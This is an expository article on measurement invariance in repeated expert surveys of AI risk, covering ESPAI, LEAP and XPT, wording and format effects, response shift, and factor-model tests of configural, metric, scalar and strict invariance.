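# Measurement Invariance in Repeated Expert Surveys on AI Risk

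## What can change between two waves of an expert survey?

In an expert survey on AI risk, people who work on the technology estimate how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A few organisations repeat their surveys in waves to follow expert opinion over time. The average answer can change between waves even if no expert has changed their mind, although such a change is usually taken as a shift in opinion. The organisers may have reworded a question or moved it within the questionnaire, different people may have replied, or experts may have come to understand the same words and percentages differently. Most of these other explanations are ruled out if the survey has measurement invariance, which means that people with the same belief give the same distribution of answers whichever wave they are in. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure beliefs, attitudes and abilities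 that nobody can observe directly.

The largest repeated survey in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the share of respondents who put at least 10% on the worst category fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The mean probability on that category fell from 14% to 9%, while the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

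The typical answer stayed the same, and the change came mostly from people who had given higher numbers. Because the worried group is cut off at 10%, a respondent who writes 10% in one wave and 8% in the next drops out of it, although the forecast has hardly changed. Sampling chance is still an unlikely explanation for the ten-point difference. This question had 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, and if both groups were random samples, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points.

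### Belief, instrument and population

The AI Impacts survey records the percentage a researcher enters, which is only an indirect measure of her belief about extinction. To produce that number, she has to read the question, decide what it refers to, recall a view or form one on the spot, and turn that view into a percentage. Forming one on the spot is probably common, since in 2023 only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of these steps can come out differently a year later, so her answer can change even if her belief has not.

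A difference between two waves can therefore come from the belief, from the instrument or from the population.

Researchers had good reason to change their beliefs between the 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts ran the first from June to early August 2022 and the second in October 2023. In the fourteen months between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters on AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments began to work on regulation. Forecasts on other matters did change. The aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It is less clear how these developments should have affected worry, since a researcher might find earlier arrival alarming or might take comfort from the new attention to safety.

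The instrument is everything the organisers put in front of the respondent, including the wording and order of the questions, the answer format, and the mode (a web form, a telephone call, an interview). The organisers describe the third wave as a rerun of the earlier two, with almost all questions identical (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). They added questions in 2023, some of them about a range of possible harms, and a new question can change how people answer the old ones next to it. Katja Grace, who leads the project, mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method (2025) that half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw human extinction given as an example. Someone who has just rated deepfakes may find extinction far-fetched by comparison, or may already be worried when they reach it.

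The population can change because the organisers invite different people or because different people reply. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. About 17% of the people it contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Of those who started, 73% finished in 2022 and 95% in 2023.

A composition effect is a change in the average caused by a change in who answers. Suppose the field had two camps, one in which 60% of people give the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and one in which 30% do. A sample with three fifths of its members from the first camp would produce the 2022 figure of 48%, and a sample with 27% from the first camp would produce 38%, even if nobody changed their opinion. This requires a very large shift in the mix, however, and Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents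 who had published at the two original conferences, 58% of the total, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Whether a composition effect counts as an error depends on the claim. If thousands of young researchers with calmer views enter the field, the opinion of "AI researchers" has shifted, even though no individual has changed their mind. But if the calmer researchers were already in the field and the organisers only began inviting them in 2023, the field's opinion has not changed. Headlines about experts becoming less worried rarely distinguish these cases from each other or from one in which individual experts changed their minds.

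### New respondents or the same ones

There are two basic ways to repeat a survey. In a repeated cross-section, the organisers draw a new sample at each wave. In a panel, they return to the same people.

If a panel of the same 300 people answers in June and again in December, a difference between the two averages cannot come from a different mix of respondents. The organisers can also see individual changes that cancel out in the total. A ten-point fall in the share of researchers who are worried might mean that 10% stopped worrying and nobody started, or that 25% stopped and 15% started. Opinion is less stable in the second case, but surveys of two separate samples cannot distinguish it from the first.

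Panels also lose members, and those who leave may differ from those who stay, which brings back the composition effect. Those who stay get practice with the survey. They may look up a topic because they expect to be asked about it again, or repeat their last answer to be consistent, and after a year they are no longer typical of the experts they represent. Drawing a new sample for each wave avoids most of these problems and keeps up with a growing field, since recent entrants have the same chance of an invitation as everyone else. However, the organisers must keep the rule for choosing people constant and hope that the same sorts of people reply each time.

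Under either design, organisers may change the wording of the questions between waves. Even if they keep it fixed, they cannot control how respondents interpret it.

### Three surveys: ESPAI, LEAP and XPT

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers, everyone with a paper at one of six venues for whom it could find an address, and offered to pay them for taking part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on risk. Respondents fill in a web questionnaire once. AI Impacts assigns many of the questions and their variants at random, so two respondents may see rather different surveys.

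The survey has had four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and AI Impacts posted the results of the last one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although the result still awaited formal validation in October. Respondents to any later wave have good reasons to answer differently from those in 2024, so it would be a mistake to treat every shift as an artefact.

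The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a panel survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month since June 2025, the institute has questioned more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It also questions 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants give numerical forecasts, mostly of things that can be checked later, and explain their reasoning in writing.

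LEAP surveys the same people on a different subject each month, which limits what it can show about change until they answer the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question from the opening wave in the survey it launched on 20 April 2026, and it reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while that survey was still open, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to a benchmark that panellists were forecasting. Anyone who answered after that date could use evidence that earlier respondents did not have, so beliefs may have changed within a single wave.

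The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place once, from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural disease, answered dozens of shorter-run questions, and then tried to change one another's minds. The organisers paid those who wrote persuasive arguments and those who best predicted other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. XPT is therefore a short panel over those five months, but only a single wave for comparisons with other years.

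XPT's experts also differed from ESPAI's. The XPT group volunteered for months of work, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Extinction risk is a central concern of that movement. According to a reader's comment below the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Treating the difference between an XPT median from 2022 and an ESPAI median from 2023 as a trend would ignore that both the population and the instrument changed.

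### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Respondents can come to interpret a question differently even when its wording stays the same. The standard terms for this come from workplace research. In the 1970s, consultants ran programmes to improve how organisations worked and evaluated the programmes by giving staff the same questionnaire before and after. Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager pointed out in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976) that such a programme may change both the workplace and the standards by which staff judge it. They distinguished three kinds of change.

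Alpha change is a real change in the thing being measured, with the respondent using the same concept and units as before. For example, a researcher who in 2022 put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 12% reads a year's worth of safety research, finds some of it convincing, and now puts the chance at 6%. She means the same thing by "extremely bad" and "6%" as she would have a year earlier. This is what people usually mean when they say that experts have become less worried.

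With beta change, the respondent recalibrates the scale. For example, a researcher might write 10% in 2022 to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Over the following year, public figures state their own probabilities of doom in interviews, and 10% becomes a sign of serious alarm. The researcher is as alarmed as before, but he now writes 5% to express the same attitude, so he no longer counts among the respondents who answer 10% or more.

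Gamma change occurs when respondents redefine the concept being measured. The survey gives only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome, human extinction, and respondents have to decide what else belongs in the category. AI Impacts concedes in the FAQ that it is not entirely clear which outcomes respondents have in mind, and Grace notes that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. A researcher might count permanent rule by an AI-equipped dictatorship as "extremely bad" in 2022, then read a good deal about extinction and, by 2023, reserve that category for it and move the dictatorship up to "on balance bad". She would then assign a lower probability to "extremely bad" even though her forecast of what will happen hasn't changed.

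Beta and gamma change are both forms of what psychologists call response shift, a change in how the same person understands or uses a question or its scale. Golembiewski and his co-authors had in mind people who answer twice, but a whole profession can shift in the same way, and a new sample will then carry the new usage into the next wave. AI Impacts argues that its nearly constant questions let it report changes over time accurately. Constant wording does remove an important source of error, but it can't prevent a year of public argument from changing how experts understand the words.

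### One question cannot separate them

With only one item, a change in belief looks the same as a change in how respondents interpret or use the item. The mean probability that ESPAI respondents put on an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between two waves. Suppose the population had stayed the same. If respondents understood the concept and used the scale as before, their belief fell by five points. If their belief did not change, they came to report it with a number five points lower. The drop could also combine the two, with two points from one and three from the other. All of these explanations predict the same pair of averages.

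A larger sample would estimate the 14% and the 9% more precisely but would not explain the difference between them. A panel could show that particular people went from 10% to 5%, but not whether they had become less worried or had started to use the number 10 differently. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the item. Organisers can ask several questions about the same belief and look for one whose answers change differently from the rest, though they must assume that at least one question has kept its meaning. They can also give the old and new versions of a question to random halves of the same wave, which measures the effect of rewording but not of a change in meaning when the wording stays the same. ESPAI provides little basis for comparing several questions about the same belief, because each respondent sees the "extremely bad" category once and, near the end of the questionnaire,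 answers one of three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

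## How far do wording, answer format and question order move answers about AI risk?

Organisers can measure how much the questionnaire affects answers in a single wave by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the respondents. The halves in this split-ballot experiment hold the same beliefs on average, so a difference between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the versions. Varying questions about AI has produced some differences larger than the changes reported between waves.

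### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect comes from a survey of the public. Alongside XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 6% for the tournament's experts and 1% for its superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%, compared with 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

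In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians are lower than the percentages by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

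The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Someone who has to give a percentage may think only of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and would rarely write 0.00001%. The examples could also explain the result on their own, since they extended the scale down to 1 in 10 million and the median answer was close to that. To separate the two effects, the institute would have to ask for percentages with and without the examples, and for 1 in X with and without them. The follow-up was also a second survey rather than a random half of the first, so opinions could have changed in between, although such a large change is hard to believe.

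The experiment involved members of the public, and experts may react differently. An employee of the institute, commenting personally on the announcement, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are fluent in probabilities. A reader replied that a weaker effect could still be very large. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, their 3% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

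Katja Grace defends the ESPAI figures in AI Impacts' FAQ, arguing that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She adds that many respondents gave much higher numbers, which can't all be confused attempts at tiny ones. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers, even though they had had more chances to come across other rare events. In the 2023 wave, their median for extinction or a similar outcome was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it.

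Grace's first argument is weaker than it looks, because the graduates' median was also 5% until the institute changed the question. The comparison by amount of thought is also hard to interpret, since people may think about AI risk because it worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Her stronger point is that nobody has shown the tiny numbers to be more reliable. The examples could lower answers just as percentages could raise them.

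When she wrote the FAQ in 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and nobody appears to have published a test on AI experts since. The institute's research agenda in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had included better methods for eliciting low probabilities. According to that post, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but overestimate its probability when asked to consider it, a difficulty that would affect any answer format.

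### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI has tested how answer format affects experts' answers, though for forecasts of dates. A random half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half get three future dates and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by each one. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and average the curves.

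In 2023, 875 respondents were asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach given probabilities, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away. For the 837 who were instead asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, it was 34 years away. Asking about given numbers of years had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, but it does not explain that drop because AI Impacts used both formats in both waves. The longer of the 2023 forecasts from the two formats, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the average wait for a 50% chance, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

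The same two formats had much less effect in another survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when there would be an AI system that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. After curves were fitted to the answers, the results from the two formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.88).

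The raw answers do differ for distant dates. Researchers given fixed dates gave a median probability of 70% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities expected a 90% probability by then. Among the public, the answers were 60% by 2100 and 90% by 2075. Dreksler and colleagues note that respondents with fixed probabilities could not answer "never", which may have produced earlier dates. ESPAI's respondents could type "never", and in 2023 Grace and colleagues counted it as 100 million years. An analyst therefore can't use the factor of two from ESPAI's HLMI question to correct a different survey, or even a different question.

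### HLMI and the full automation of labour

Answers differ more between two ESPAI questions that seem to describe nearly the same event. HLMI concerns every task, while full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a world with HLMI should be at or close to full automation. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The forecasts for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

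The difference in wording is only one possible cause of the gap. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, which should make forecasts earlier. The full-automation group answered different questions first. Its members estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and that respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than they seem.

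AI Impacts also approached the date indirectly by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area and how far it had come towards human-level performance in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

### Four questions about catastrophe

All ESPAI respondents answer a question about the long-run impact of HLMI and one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 results for all four questions were as follows.

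| Outcome that respondents considered | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" impact, assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

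The last three questions form a split-ballot experiment, and the answers are partly coherent. Fewer people gave a high probability when the catastrophe had to happen within a century, as expected, since the time limit excludes some cases. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it should also have received a lower probability, but it received a higher one. The four-point difference in the shares could be due to chance in groups of this size, but the medians also differ. Respondents may find a catastrophe more likely when the question names a mechanism, because they can picture how it would happen.

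The gap between the question everyone answers and the first extinction wording is larger for means. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the extinction question with an audience at Harvard, gives the mean for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances as 16.2%. An "extremely bad" impact should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, since the category includes extinction and respondents were told to assume that HLMI exists. The answer format is a plausible reason for the discrepancy. Respondents who divide 100 points among five outcomes have to take points from the other four to raise the worst one, while respondents who give a single probability do not. This seven-point difference is larger than the five-point fall in the "extremely bad" mean between 2022 and 2023.

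Grace and colleagues consider the four sets of answers mostly consistent. The answers do agree on their main claim, since the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction under every wording AI Impacts used. Wording had more effect on the share of researchers who gave at least 10%, which ranged from 38% to 51% within one wave.

ESPAI can also be used to study question order, since only about half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday harms before they reached the "extremely bad" category. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, so other researchers can check whether those respondents answered differently from the rest.

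### Should respondents have to assume HLMI?

Some researchers object to the premise of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questionnaire. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that some questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. In his view, almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

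Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should find out. She added in the FAQ that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even rough guesses from researchers can refute this. Policymakers also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they state it.

Assuming that HLMI will exist keeps questions about its effects separate from the question of whether it will come, which ESPAI covers elsewhere. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance if it does, puts the overall chance of HLMI leading to that outcome at 5%. Dietterich's objection is justified when a journalist reports the 10% as the researcher's overall estimate.

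The assumption probably does not explain the high numbers, since the three extinction questions omit it and larger shares of respondents gave at least 10% on them. The comparison is imperfect because respondents reached those questions after the one about HLMI and may still have had the assumption in mind. Van Erven's complaint also has limited bearing on the numbers, because the wording that named a mechanism, loss of control, received the highest probabilities.

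O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that the format hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other views of risk. Their survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 included an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

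This result is compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The samples also differ, because O'Donovan and colleagues invited authors of online preprints and did not pay them. But a newspaper could cite ESPAI to report that researchers fear extinction, and O'Donovan and colleagues' survey to report that hardly any do.

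### LEAP's scenario question

Organisers can also misread their own question. In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, initially reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

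Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of victory. Similarly, suppose a LEAP panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She should expect a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is 1.5 times her probability.

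The institute's researchers defended the design, arguing that they can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than that of any one member, who might say "rapid" whatever happened. But they accepted the criticism of the reporting and corrected the announcement, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

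The correction can't show which question the panellists thought they were answering. One of them, a superforecaster, later said that he had given a probability. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of two different quantities.

Critics also questioned the range of scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Panellists had no option for less progress, which may have led them to treat the slow scenario as a minimum. The institute answered that "best match" also covers slower worlds, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Its researchers said in November 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and that they would share the results, but they do not appear to have published them yet.

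### When a wording effect leaves the trend intact

A survey instrument can distort every answer and still measure change correctly if the average distortion is the same in each wave. A reported average is the average belief plus the effect of the instrument, so the difference between two waves is the change in belief plus any change in that effect. Suppose a wording adds four points to everyone's answer in both waves, and the true average falls from 10% to 7%. The survey then reports 14% and 11%, which are both too high but still show the correct fall of three points.

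The effect may multiply answers instead of adding to them. ESPAI's fixed-years format roughly doubled the estimated time to HLMI in 2023. If a format always doubles the answer, a true change from 20 years to 15 appears as a change from 40 to 30, which has the right direction and proportion but is twice as many years. Even an effect that adds a constant amount can distort the share of respondents above a cut-off. If a question adds four percentage points to every answer, the share who answer 10% or more is the share who believe 6% or more, which may change at a different rate from the share who believe 10% or more.

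If the organisers change the wording between waves, its effect no longer cancels out when the waves are compared. If AI Impacts had asked about extinction within 100 years in one wave and about loss of control in the next, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance could have risen from 41% to 51% without anyone changing their mind. That 10-point rise would be as large as the fall ESPAI reported for its "extremely bad" category between 2022 and 2023.

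AI Impacts has tried to avoid this. In the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, the last date is 40 years away, while the other milestones use 50. This was a mistake in an earlier wave, and the organisers kept it so that the answers would remain comparable. When they added an example about biased AI to a question on safety research in 2023, they showed the new version to only half of the respondents. The two halves gave almost identical answers, so Grace and colleagues combined them.

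Surveys are harder to compare if the wording stays the same but its effect changes. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full-automation date moved 26 years later, so a reader who followed only one question would have reached a different conclusion about how expert expectations had changed. Chance may explain part of this, since only 97 people answered the full-automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. But a constant wording effect cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap changed.

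Publicity can also change how panellists interpret a question. Those who followed the dispute over LEAP's scenarios may read the question more carefully if the institute repeats it. Someone who answered in 2025 with their own 20% probability of rapid progress might now answer with the 30% of votes they expect that scenario to receive, even though neither their forecast nor the question has changed.

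## What does measurement invariance require, and how is it tested?

Organisers who ask several questions about the same belief can look for one question whose answers changed differently from the rest. Measurement invariance is a precise condition based on this comparison, and psychometricians have developed a sequence of tests for it.

### The condition

The usual definition comes from a 1989 paper by the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out what it implies for the statistical models that researchers fit to questionnaires. For a survey with several waves, the condition is:

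P(answers | belief, wave) = P(answers | belief)

The vertical bar means "given". If you know what an expert believes, learning which wave she took part in does not help you predict her answers. Two experts with the same level of concern may still answer differently, because one is in a hurry or reads a word in an unusual way. Invariance requires only that they have the same chance of giving each answer.

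Beliefs can change by any amount without violating this condition. The mix of respondents can also change, as long as newcomers understand and use the questions in the same way as everyone else. A survey can therefore pass every test in this section and still show a composition effect, because the tests concern the instrument, not the population.

Meredith also points out that invariance across one grouping does not guarantee it across a finer one. A questionnaire might work the same way in 2022 and 2023 for respondents as a whole, but differently for academics and industry researchers within each wave.

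### How a change in belief reaches an answer

Testing the condition requires a model that connects beliefs to answers. The most common one is the factor model. For one item in wave t, it is:

yₜ = νₜ + λₜηₜ + εₜ

Here y is a respondent's answer and η (eta) is the latent variable, in this case her concern about AI. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected answer when the latent variable is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when the latent variable rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects her answer to this item, and it averages zero. Each item has its own intercept, loading and error.

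Concern has no natural unit, so analysts often set the average of the latent variable to 0 and its variance to 1 in the first wave. An average of 0.25 in the second wave then means that average concern has risen by a quarter of a first-wave standard deviation. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations between items. If people who give high answers to one concern question also tend to give high answers to the others, the model represents this as the effect of the latent variable on all the questions.

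The errors cancel out in the average over many respondents. This leaves νₜ + λₜκₜ, where κ (kappa) is the average of the latent variable in that wave. Subtracting the first wave's average from the second's gives:

change in average answer = (ν₂ − ν₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁)

Only λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁) comes from a change in belief, and its size depends on the item's loading. The difference between the intercepts comes from a change in the instrument, such as a new wording that leads everyone to answer half a point higher. The term with λ₂ − λ₁ appears when answers to the item depend more or less strongly on concern than before. Its size depends on where the analyst sets the zero of the latent variable, so when an item's loading has changed, the change in answers can't be cleanly divided between belief and instrument.

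### Four levels of invariance

Analysts distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in both waves | What analysts can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent variable | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships between the latent variable and other things |
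| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average of the latent variable, and average answers on a continuous scale |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Average answers in ordered categories, and how reliable the answers are |

Configural invariance can fail when respondents change how they understand a concept. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (Faleh, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which psychotherapy patients rated their working relationship with their therapist after each session. At first they distinguished between agreeing on tasks, agreeing on goals and having a personal bond, but in later sessions most answered as if there were just one overall quality. The opposite could happen to AI researchers, whose general concern might split into separate worries about misuse and loss of control. An average over all the concern items would then measure a single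 attitude in one wave and a mixture of two in the next.

If the loadings are equal, a one-unit difference in concern has the same effect on the answer to a given question in both waves. An analyst can then ask, for example, whether concern has become more closely related to expecting high-level machine intelligence soon, but can't yet say whether average concern has risen, because the intercepts may have changed.

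Comparing averages over time requires scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts. The equation above then reduces to λ(κ₂ − κ₁). Meredith expressed this as the requirement that all differences in average answers come from differences in the latent variable. Error variances need not be equal for this comparison, because the errors average zero whatever their variance. Error variances do matter when respondents choose from a few ordered categories, and some methodologists, including Wu, Li and Zumbo, consider strict invariance, which adds equal error variances, necessary for any comparison.

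### An example with one reworded question

In a hypothetical survey, four questions measure concern about AI, each with a loading of 0.8. Average concern rises by 0.25 between two waves, so the average answer to each question should rise by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. However, the organisers reworded the fourth question before the second wave, which raised its intercept by 0.60.

| Item | Rise due to belief | Rise due to rewording | Reported rise |
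|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

If the organisers publish the average of the four items, they will report a rise of 0.35. Experts have become more concerned, but 0.15 of that rise, or 43%, is an artefact. An analyst who fitted a factor model and wrongly assumed equal intercepts would overstate the change by the same proportion, estimating that concern had risen by about 0.35 / 0.8 = 0.44 instead of 0.25.

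### The test sequence

To test for invariance, the analyst fits the factor model several times, each time requiring more of its parameters to be equal. These models are nested, meaning that each is a special case of the previous one. Added constraints can never improve a model's fit to the data, so the analyst tests whether they worsen it by more than chance would explain.

Analysts usually measure fit with the chi-square statistic, which grows as the averages, variances and correlations implied by the model move further from those in the data. If a set of constraints is correct, the increase in chi-square from adding them follows a known distribution that depends on the number of constraints. An increase that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time counts as evidence against the constraints.

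With four items and two separate samples, the sequence runs as follows.

1. **Configural model.** The analyst fits a model with one latent variable to both waves and lets every loading, intercept and error variance differ. If the fit is poor, the items do not measure a single kind of concern in both waves, and the analyst stops here.
2. **Metric model.** She makes the four loadings equal across waves. Because the loadings now fix the unit of concern in both waves, she can estimate the variance of concern in the second wave, which takes up one of the four constraints. The test has three degrees of freedom, and chi-square has to rise by more than 7.8 for her to reject equal loadings.
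3. **Scalar model.** She makes the four intercepts equal and estimates average concern in the second wave, so this test also has three degrees of freedom. In the example, the scalar model should fail, because no single change in concern can raise three items by 0.20 and the fourth by 0.80.
4. **Strict model.** She makes the four error variances equal, which adds four constraints.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) followed this sequence for a questionnaire about how threatening people find AI, comparing three areas of AI application rather than survey waves. Making the loadings equal raised chi-square by 26.2 with 16 degrees of freedom, which was just acceptable (p = 0.052). Making the intercepts equal raised it by a further 32.6, also with 16 degrees of freedom, which was not acceptable (p = 0.008). Relaxing two of the intercept constraints reduced this increase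 to 21.3, which was acceptable (p = 0.094). Strict invariance clearly failed, with an increase of 123.1 for 24 degrees of freedom. The averages of the latent variables can be compared across the three areas if the two relaxed constraints were the right ones, but comparing the plain averages of the answers is less well justified.

### How much worse is too much worse?

The chi-square test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so in a large survey it can reject invariance over a difference too small to matter. Suppose the items and the latent variable in the invented example all have a variance of 1, and rewording raises the fourth intercept by only 0.06. This adds 0.015 to the four-item average, a negligible change. With 200 respondents in each wave, the expected increase in chi-square is about 4, and the test would usually not reject equal intercepts. With 5,000 in each wave, the expected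 increase is about 22, and the test would almost always reject them.

In 2002 Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed a rule that depends less on sample size. It uses the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. The analyst keeps a set of constraints if adding them lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01.

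Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, simulated data with known violations of invariance and examined how several fit indices responded. The CFI and the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, were about equally sensitive to unequal loadings, intercepts and error variances. The SRMR responded mainly to unequal loadings. Many researchers now use a joint rule based on Chen's work. For example, *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) used a rule for samples of more than 300 that treats a drop of at least 0.010 in the CFI, supported by a rise of at least 0.015 in the RMSEA, as a sign that invariance has failed.

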